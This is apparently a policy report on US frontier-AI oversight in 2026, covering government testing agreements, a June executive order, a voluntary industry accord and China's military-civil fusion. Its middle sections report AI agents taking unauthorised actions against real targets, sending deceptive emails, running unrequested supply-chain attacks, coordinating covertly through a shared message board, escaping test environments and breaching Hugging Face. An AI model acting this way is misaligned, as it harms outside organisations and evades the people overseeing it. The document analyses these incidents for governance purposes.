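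The budget for Genesis also fits a science programme. Berg and Ho estimate that an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $122 billion a year, while federal commitments to Genesis total a little over $5 billion. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* reports that members of Congress questioned Trump's science adviser about cuts to research on the day of a Genesis announcement. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, writing in Townhall, thinks the mission should concentrate on curing cancer before Trump leaves office. He evidently does not regard it as a race to superintelligence, and he would like the companies to put less effort into that race.

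Genesis-Science-1 is the best single piece of evidence that Genesis is not a government drive to build superintelligence first. A government with that aim would probably not ask a start-up to find its own computing power, or let it give the model's weights away. No frontier company has merged with another or handed the state control of its research. Genesis is a science programme with a weapons branch, and so far the label "Manhattan Project" fits its sponsors' ambition better than the work itself.

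### Could the laboratories house a national project?

The programme could still make a national project easier to start, because a later government could repurpose the shared logins, vetting procedures and standard contracts that the department is developing.

Computing power is the obvious obstacle. Myshatyn (2026), in *Genesis Mission*, puts the combined speed of the department's supercomputers at more than 4 × 10²¹ low-precision operations a second, while drawing about 230 megawatts of electricity. Berg and Ho's national project would draw 7.4 gigawatts, 32 times as much. If all the department's machines ran for 100 days at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, as Berg and Ho assume for theirs, they would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ operations. That is 7 per cent of Berg and Ho's total, but about 35 times the computation used to train the largest model of mid-2025.

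In practice the laboratories would manage much less. Developers do part of their training at higher precision, which is slower. The total probably includes machines still under construction, and the computers are at different sites and are also used for other work. Venado is well suited to running a frontier model but far too small to train one. It has roughly 2,500 of Nvidia's combined processor-and-graphics chips, about a ten-thousandth of the 27 million chips in one of Berg and Ho's estimates.

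The laboratories are better equipped for the parts of a project that need secrecy than for those that need large amounts of electricity. They have guarded sites, classified networks, and contractors who are used to managing scientists for the state. One laboratory could house the few hundred researchers whom Aschenbrenner imagined at a secure site, although many leading AI researchers are foreign nationals who would struggle to get a clearance. The laboratories already test models for weapons knowledge and could do the same for the project. Training would most likely stay in the companies' data centres, so the government would still need the companies' cooperation or a law that compelled it.

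Putting a national project in the laboratories would also recreate the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest, because the Energy Department would both promote the AI and judge whether it was safe.

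## Government access to unreleased models and the 2026 White House accord

No federal law requires an AI company to show the government a model before releasing it. The nuclear agency tested Claude because Anthropic agreed, and the government's other tests of unreleased models also depend on the companies' consent. The officials who receive this access have changed since 2024. A civilian standards institute began the work, but the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon now make most of the important decisions.

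### The civilian institute

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a small office within the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Two months later, in the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), President Biden divided testing among several agencies. He made the institute the companies' main contact in government and told it to lead voluntary, unclassified tests before models were released. The tests would cover a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, its behavior when acting on its own and, where appropriate, privacy, discrimination and free expression. Biden assigned testing for nuclear risks to the Energy Department and gave the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of what a model could add to offensive cyber operations.

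The institute had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before release, if the companies cooperated. If it found a serious danger to the public, it would tell the developer and recommend a remedy, but the developer would not have to adopt it.

Biden also made the institute responsible for judging whether a model was dangerous to the public, and left the agency that wanted to use it to judge whether it was good enough for a military or intelligence task. This meant that agencies assessed models they were keen to buy, but the institute had no stake in the outcome. Other agencies had to send the institute their test results within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules, so one civilian office would have seen most of the government's findings.

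Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI remained the companies' main contact, but its purpose was narrower. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, describes work on national security risks and on "the state of international AI competition". The description no longer includes discrimination or privacy.

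The May 2026 agreements were with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover testing before and after release and allow CAISI to test in classified environments, with evaluators from other agencies taking part. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals do not hide what the models can do. Testing these versions does not measure how well the safeguards will hold after release, which requires a separate test of the finished version. The practice also gives government offices access to models that will carry out requests the released versions refuse.

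Industry seemed happy with this arrangement. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* quotes a vice president of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, calling CAISI "the right institutional home" for such work. Four weeks later, Trump assigned the most important decision to the NSA.

### What the British institute found

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work for the British government and has published results that were awkward for the companies and for itself.

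In July 2026 the institute ran cybersecurity evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, deliberately giving the models internet access and switching off key filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, sent deceptive emails, and tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software. The institute said it did not fully understand why the models had moved from the test environment to real targets.

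The 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, so they are weak evidence that Mythos 5 is eight times as prone to such actions as its rival. They are much better evidence that a government body can cause the harm it is trying to measure when it removes a model's safeguards and connects it to the internet. The institute is now building network controls and real-time monitoring.

In a later test, run entirely in simulation, the institute gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra a cyber task with OpenAI's filters off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victim through software the victim relies on) against targets outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. Astra may try such attacks more often, or it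 may succeed more often when it tries, and completion rates don't show which. Because the filters were off, the figure also doesn't show how often the public version would do this.

CAISI has told the public much less about American models. The only CAISI finding that Nextgov/FCW mentions is that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was weaker in areas such as accuracy, security and cost. If an American test in a classified environment had gone wrong as the British one did, outsiders would probably not have heard.

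### The order of 2 June 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026 alarmed the Trump administration because the model seemed able to find weaknesses in much of the world's software. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street banks. Trump was due to sign an order on such models on 21 May with technology executives present, but cancelled because he disliked the text. He told reporters that he did not want to endanger the United States' lead over China. He signed a version on 2 June without a ceremony (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order*).

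The parts that matter most to AI companies are in section 3 of the White House's text of the order.

Section 3(a) requires officials to develop a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities and to set the level at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cyber agency CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. He is not required to consult Commerce, which is consulted only on the design of the overall scheme, through NIST. CAISI therefore has no guaranteed role in deciding which models qualify, although that is the decision its 40 evaluations would best inform.

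The criteria concern only cyber capabilities. A model could be expert at designing pathogens and still fall below the threshold.

Section 3(b)(i) leaves it to the developer to ask the government whether a model under development is covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that because the criteria are secret, a company may not know in advance whether its model meets them, and the public cannot comment on them as it usually can on a federal standard.

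**Early access.** Under section 3(b)(ii), a developer can give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before the date when it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". News reports generally describe this as a month before public release. The difference matters for a model like Mythos, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations, including banks, without releasing it to the public. Under these terms, the government would have seen it before those organisations did. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that allowed two days would be within the terms.

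Earlier drafts set a 90-day window, and Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) presents the reduction as the main sign of industry's influence. A shorter window limits what testers can find. Running a set of automated cyber tasks takes days, but building a realistic network to test a new kind of attack, or repeating a surprising result, can take much longer.

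Section 3(b)(iii) of the order has the government and the developer choose together which organisations get early access as trusted partners. A bank or hospital that can scan its software with the new model before criminals get something similar has an advantage over them, and over other banks and hospitals. In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the administration denies that it is "in the business of picking winners and losers", but helping to choose the partners comes close to that. Trump also told CISA in the order to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, which should spread the benefit a little more widely.

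Section 3(c) states that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 as a legal basis for licences, but Congress could still create them, and a later president could issue a different order. Ropes & Gray expects the voluntary terms to become harder to refuse once most large companies follow them, since a company that stays out will have to explain why.

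Under section 5(c), a standard clause, nobody can go to court to enforce the order against the government. A developer that hands over a model therefore depends on whatever separate agreement it signs about confidentiality, copying and use.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". He is partly right, although CAISI kept testing throughout. The administration restored high-level political attention to the tests and put a different agency in charge.

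### The unpublished framework

Trump gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August they presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, who agreed to it. The administration said it would not publish the text. Nearly everything the public knows about its contents comes from unnamed sources, many of them quoted or summarised by Nolan.

By these accounts, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. Several officials from different agencies run the review. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the company's own employees have only limited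 use of it.

Asking for nearly finished models makes the tests more accurate, because a model can change a good deal in the last weeks of training. But it leaves little time to fix serious problems, and by then the company may have been using the model internally for months. Limiting staff access during the review would reduce that internal use for 30 days at most.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, seem to be outside the framework. This makes some sense, since a government cannot review a Chinese model before release if the company will not submit it. But the framework does nothing about open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that come close to American ones, even though the administration worries about them. American companies that publish weights are unsure whether they could submit a model, and some fear that customers will prefer rivals whose products look "government-approved".

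Critics with very different politics objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer, who opposes most AI regulation, called the accord a "de facto licensing regime" devised behind closed doors. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has co-sponsored a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would move the oversight to a civilian agency. In September a coalition was still asking for the text. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) argues that Congress needs the text to write its own rules, and that the public must be able to oversee a government that reviews frontier models.

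The administration has a fair case for keeping the tests secret. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a hostile state could learn which attacks worry the NSA. That reasoning does not apply to the definitions, the list of trusted partners, or the rules on what the government may do with a model while it has access, because none of these would help a developer cheat.

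### The NSA as judge and user

The NSA breaks into foreign computer networks and protects the US government's own secret ones. A model that is good at finding flaws in software is useful for both. The NSA therefore has more to gain than most organisations from having such a model, and it also decides whether a model is dangerous enough to count as "covered". According to press reports, the NSA was using Mythos within weeks of its announcement.

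The NSA could set the threshold low to see more models early. It could also use the 30 days to collect flaws for its own operations while the owners of the affected software know nothing about them. And because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, the department could use the agency's judgement against suppliers in a dispute. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told O'Brien that giving the NSA's director so much discretion was a "dangerous precedent" that could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic.

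The third danger is smaller than it first appears. Designation carries no penalty and a company can refuse to take part, so any harm would have to come indirectly, through slow reviews or the choice of trusted partners. The second danger is more serious. US agencies already use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report a software flaw to its maker or keep it for spying, but officials designed that process for flaws that people found one at a time. A model that finds hundreds in a week would probably overwhelm it, leaving flaws unfixed while they await review.

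On the other hand, nobody in government knows more about breaking into computers than the NSA. A civilian tester can see that a model has completed an exercise, but may not know whether the method would work against a well-defended foreign ministry. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* makes a similar point about government testing in general, listing classified intelligence and secure computing environments among the things no company can replicate. Biden had also chosen the NSA for classified cyber tests. The White House presents the whole order as a way to get the best and safest technology to defenders quickly.

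The order also partly addresses the worry about hoarded flaws. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA, the AI industry and critical infrastructure operators. If five companies scan the same banking software with five models, they will find many of the same flaws, and some of their scans may disrupt the systems they are checking. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scans, confirm which flaws are real, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches. Putting the Treasury in the lead was sensible because it has banks to protect and no foreign hacking operations that would benefit from keeping flaws secret.

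Section 2(d) does not require the NSA to disclose a flaw it finds while reviewing an unreleased model. The early-access clause mentions restrictions on "use", and a strict restriction could bar the agency from withholding such flaws or running the model in operations. The administration has not made public whether the agreements contain one.

The NSA's expertise is a good reason for it to run the tests, but a weaker reason for it to have the final say on the results, because a civilian official could read the agency's findings and make the designation. The Navy's submarine programme gave several offices the power to stop certification so that no single office's interests would decide the matter. The June order gives other officials only the right to advise.

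### The breach of Hugging Face

In early May 2026 OpenAI was using large numbers of AI agents to evaluate an unreleased model on security tasks. Agents that could not finish their tasks under the normal constraints began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. According to Nolan, two OpenAI security researchers, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, said at a conference in August that the notes grew into a kind of message board, where the agents shared partial methods of attack and divided up the work.

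Between 11 and 13 July, agents from this system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a *Brief independent investigation* on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them rather than to get the answers.

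Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone, and no criminal had stolen the model. The June order barely covers this kind of event. Trump wrote it mainly to address the misuse of released models, so its review comes shortly before launch. OpenAI's agents began coordinating during internal testing, about two months before the attack, so a review of launch-ready models would have come too late. The order's section on crime, which tells the attorney general to prioritise cases of unlawful access using AI, is also a poor fit, because the main computer-crime statute punishes people who intend to break in.

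At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also breached outside organisations during tests. In early August, Meta became the third large developer to report such a case. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model reached the internet because the testing company Irregular had misconfigured the environment. The model then broke into another company's systems and changed them.

These incidents weakened the case for letting each company police its own tests. On 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies take in embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company and can watch its models during development. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators would suit the Hugging Face case better than a pre-launch review, since they might have noticed the message board in May. Their value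 depends on whether they can see internal systems without asking first and report to someone outside even when the company would rather they didn't.

### The accord of 29 September

Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House on 29 September. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to monitor safety, an external auditor, and a board committee to check that the company keeps its commitments. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks and Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI.

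Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Trump's phrase "morally binding" has no legal meaning. Still, the accord is better suited than the June order to what had happened in July, because it concerns whether a company controls its own models, including unreleased ones, while the order concerns what a model could do in the wrong hands.

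Its design comes from corporate finance, where managers keep internal controls, an outside auditor checks them and a board committee hears the auditor's findings. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves important questions open. The comparison with finance shows some of them. US law requires public companies to have an audit, and accountants have agreed rules for deciding whether books are accurate, but nobody has comparable rules for deciding whether an AI agent is under control. An AI company can also choose, pay and replace its own auditor. This puts the auditor in much the same position as NASA's safety staff, whose funding depended on the managers they were checking.

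The promises may have slightly more force than the signatories intended, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. It might have a case against a company that advertised its audits under the accord and then never held any. Vague promises are hard to break, however, so the commission could act only if the companies say precisely what they will do.

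### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate AI policy. "Super intelligence" is his official term for all AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Pete Hegseth is also a member, as are Vice President JD Vance and Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

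The Force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. By then, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force must report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. The charter also raises the question of whether companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. The Force may not continue after the report, since it was set up for the same 120 days.

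The task force divided its work among three committees, according to Clayton in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael's committee covers reporting and response, Kupor's covers critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's covers law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a separate group that follows up on the accord. The president's science advisers will study three kinds of risk, including one they call "model control and accountability", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). New laws and rules did not come up at the meeting.

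Michael's committee has perhaps the most useful job, designing a system for companies to give early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". (A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards.) Hugging Face and its users would have benefited from a quick warning in July.

Michael is an awkward choice to run it. He negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and wrote the memo behind its designation as a supply-chain risk. A company is now supposed to report its most embarrassing failures to an official whose department buys its products, negotiates over its safeguards and can exclude it from defence work. This gives every supplier a reason to report failures late or understate them. The Pentagon has good reason to hear about such failures, because it runs the same companies' models on classified networks, but a civilian office could collect the reports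 and pass them on.

The Force has already dealt with one case, in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton says that officials immediately told Anthropic to help those affected, patch their systems and stop it from happening again. He adds that a company cannot blame an autonomous agent: "If your product does that, you are responsible." In the same week, the Force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

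Clayton, who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed to financial regulators as a model. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that he may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards. Brokers in the United States have such a body, and it works because the law requires them to join and lets it fine or expel them. An AI body without that legal backing could write good standards, but a company that disliked them could leave.

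Democrats doubted that the Force would achieve much. Trahan objected that it lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity.

### What had happened by December

Implementation was slow through the autumn. On 5 November the Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton's. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the new task force's targets as foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters. Only the last category, which includes companies, could apply to AI developers, but a developer does not commit fraud when its agent escapes from a test.

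OpenAI seems to have made some progress on embedded evaluators. By mid-November, Zvi was referring to the company's "somewhat embedded evaluators" in the AI newsletter *AI #195*. The word "somewhat" suggests they fall short of what Amodei had proposed.

On 3 December, members of the Force met the six signatories and set dates for the accord. The table is based on the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

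| What each company agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for controls that monitor alignment and keep models from entering systems unexpectedly | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance (the company "will aim to" do this) | 31 January 2027 |

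Nine weeks after the signing, the accord had produced a timetable, but none of its deadlines had arrived. The dates are still an improvement, because an outsider can check on 1 January whether a company has named its auditor. The last two deadlines, for the standards and the first board review, fall on the same day, so a committee may be reviewing compliance with rules that are a few days old, before the auditor has had time to find anything.

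The standards are also each company's own. Six companies could adopt six different minimums, and nobody has said that they will publish them.

### What these bodies cannot compel

CAISI, the NSA and the Force cannot make a company submit a model, delay a release after a bad result, or accept an auditor it does not want. The accord does not bind companies that did not sign it, and the reported framework leaves out open-weight models. Clayton says that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, but both act under existing laws, usually after the harm has occurred.

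The government has informal power over these companies. They want contracts, permits and export licences, and its treatment of Anthropic has shown them how much a dispute can hurt them. That may be enough to get them to submit a model for testing. But this pressure is an unreliable basis for safety, because officials can also use it to get safeguards removed, and it weakens whenever an administration wants a model released quickly.

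A president can go further without new legislation. In 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order when he returned to office. He could impose a similar requirement at any time, though a company might challenge it in court and a successor could revoke it.

A lasting duty would have to come from Congress. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and measures against the theft of model weights might each attract large majorities in both parties. After the November elections the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. An AI bill needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, which Wiblin considers achievable. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and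 67 in the Senate, so it would need the support of up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Members could also attach a reporting duty to a bill that has to pass, such as the annual defence act, which Trump could then block only by vetoing the whole bill.

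## China's military-civil fusion

Supporters of an American superintelligence project often argue that China's government can already use private companies for military purposes. They are usually referring to military-civil fusion, a policy of getting the armed forces, state-owned arms makers, private firms and universities to share technology.

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged military factories to help the economy by also making civilian goods. President Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it a pillar of defence policy. According to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), Xi wants to give the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces) access to civilian technology and to make the state-owned arms makers, which have long been inefficient, compete with newcomers. Officials now use the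 term less often in public, though their goals seem unchanged.

### How the state involves companies

The governments of Fujian and Guangxi invested heavily in the drone maker Sichuan Tengden, which a former deputy chief engineer of a state aircraft design institute founded in 2016. The company later sold the PLA a medium-sized combat drone, the TB-001, which has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. Until then, the PLA had bought complete weapons almost entirely from state-owned firms.

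Universities contribute through joint research. Seven of them, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, work closely with the PLA, and one of the seven hosts a national engineering centre for drones. Tsinghua, a civilian university, has cooperation agreements with two state-owned missile and space groups. The PLA also advertises contracts on a public procurement website. Registered suppliers can get subsidies, and a firm that does well on a public contract may be invited to bid for secret ones.

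The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any firm with at least three party members. In a private company, this organisation gives officials a way to pass on the party's wishes, though it does not normally run the business.

Chinese companies also have a legal duty to assist the state. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian equipment and facilities in an emergency. Neither law generally obliges an AI company to build weapons in peacetime, and the United States also has compulsory powers under the Defense Production Act. The main difference is how well a company can contest an order. Anthropic sued the Defense Department and won in one of two courts, whereas a Chinese company would have little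 chance of beating the PLA in court.

These laws are evidence of what the Chinese state could demand. Procurement records are better evidence of what it actually gets.

### What the military buys

McFaul and his co-authors at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, used the models to extract names and prices, and checked a sample by hand. They defined "AI-related" broadly enough to include drones, logistics systems and virtual-reality training.

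In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The study focuses on the 338 that won two or more, counting subsidiaries with their parent companies where possible. It calls a company a "nontraditional vendor" if the company does not itself report state ownership.

| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts | Total known value | Average known value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
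| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

(The number of state-owned enterprises' contracts is an estimate from their total and average values.)

Nontraditional vendors made up 72 per cent of these AI suppliers to the PLA and won about 48 per cent of the contracts, but only 26 per cent of the known value. Private firms are therefore numerous, but state-owned firms still get most of the money. Of the 15 organisations that won the most contracts, 11 were state-owned or had long-standing defence ties.

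The table omits the roughly 1,200 organisations that won a single contract, because the study did not sort them by type. It also omits secret contracts, and just over a quarter of the notices gave no price. Some of the "nontraditional" firms are probably closer to the state than they admit. The most successful nontraditional firm, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts. Until 2021 it belonged to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that has worked on government surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet, and iFlytek executives were among its ultimate owners after the sale.

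The number of notices rose about 20 per cent, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. The study gives the increase as 16 per cent, which does not match its own counts. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion brought in the new suppliers. China's private technology sector was growing rapidly anyway, and many of these firms might have sought military customers without encouragement.

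All the contracts with a published price totaled $535.5 million over two years, a tiny part of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. A typical private contract of $170,000 could pay a small firm to build a translation tool or a drone simulator, perhaps using a model someone else released for free, but it would not pay for training a frontier model.

### DeepSeek and the other model makers

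DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, became famous in January 2025 for a cheap model that came close to the best American ones. That June, a senior US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. Capital Brief's *US accuses DeepSeek of aiding China's military, evading export controls* quotes the official as saying this support went "above and beyond open-source access" to its models. The official also said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry, and that it had provided services to PLA research institutions. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters could not verify the records.

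Researchers have since found documents that support part of the claim. In an investigation carried by BusinessWorld, Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. It found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek's models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one unit's request for a DeepSeek-based system to control groups of unmanned vehicles. Another unit wanted a cyber training range that would connect to DeepSeek and be capable of "intelligent attack".

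These documents show that military units want DeepSeek's models, but not that DeepSeek helps them. The company publishes its weights, so a contractor can download a model and adapt it for the PLA without asking DeepSeek. Much of the work is apparently done this way. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of tenders over six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools. Most went to private contractors, including Shanxi 100 Trust, whose hardware runs mainly on Huawei chips.

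In January 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the US House committee on China, wrote that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the Chinese military later used (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). That claim, too, concerns what the military did with the models. The official's allegation of willing help may be true, but the public has not seen the evidence for it.

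DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about military use. Alibaba and Baidu, another large AI developer, objected when the Pentagon added them to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026. Alibaba said it was "not a Chinese military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy", and Baidu called the suggestion "entirely baseless", according to WKYU's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD as aiding Chinese* (2026). The Pentagon said it listed both because they were affiliated with the ministry that oversees industry and technology. Mint's *Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are now US-designated military companies in a blacklist* notes that a company can be listed on this basis without any direct relationship with the military. Affiliation with the ministry is weak evidence of military work, since the ministry deals with companies throughout Chinese industry.

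DeepSeek's absence from another American blacklist, the Commerce Department's Entity List, does not clear it either. US officials approved adding it in 2025 but held off to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026).

Public evidence suggests that OpenAI and Google, which have agreements for classified networks, work more directly with the US military than DeepSeek or Alibaba do with the PLA. The comparison is uneven because journalists can sue the Pentagon for its contracts but have no similar way to get secret contracts from the PLA.

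DeepSeek's ties to the state are growing closer. It initially refused outside capital and state funding. In 2026 it raised 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) from investors including the government, though its founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept full voting control, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). If that is right, the state owns part of the company but has no formal say in its decisions. The state's informal influence is harder to judge, since DeepSeek now depends partly on the government's money as well as its goodwill.

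### Does China run a national superintelligence project?

The Chinese government supports AI companies in many ways, but it probably has not merged them or taken charge of a drive to build superintelligence. There is no public evidence that it has done either.

Matthew Johnson makes the best case for such a project in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Jamestown Foundation, October 2025), which argues that the party sees artificial general intelligence (AGI) as attainable and necessary. In his account, the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects companies like Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products. He quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as calling AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence "the ultimate goal". The state is certainly building computing capacity. *China's AI takes off* (East Asian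 Institute, 2026) describes a national computing network and a programme, "East Data, West Compute", that puts data centres in the west of China to serve the east. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travel to the United States.

All of this could happen without a superintelligence project. A government would also build computing centres if it wanted AI in its factories and hospitals, and it would discourage travel if it feared losing trade secrets or staff to a rival. Wu was describing his company's ambition, and American chief executives say similar things without running a government programme.

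Official policy mostly concerns the use of AI in industry. The government's "AI+" initiative does not directly mention AGI, according to a newsletter copied on Personal Learnings, and Xi did not mention it at a special Politburo session on AI. The newsletter adds that the usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, rather than AI for a single task. Some apparent references to AGI in Chinese documents may therefore be about something much like today's chatbots.

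China is also short of advanced chips, although its companies still buy restricted Nvidia processors. The shortage affects military research too. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory advertised for sixteen Nvidia H100s to use with DeepSeek and Qwen models, which is enough to run an open model but far too few to train a frontier one. A secret programme could have more, since it would not advertise for its hardware, but McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models.

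Chinese companies' open release of their models is perhaps the strongest evidence against a national project. A state that expected a decisive military advantage from its companies' models would have good reason to stop them from publishing the weights. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that DeepSeek still intends to publish its weights and that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work".

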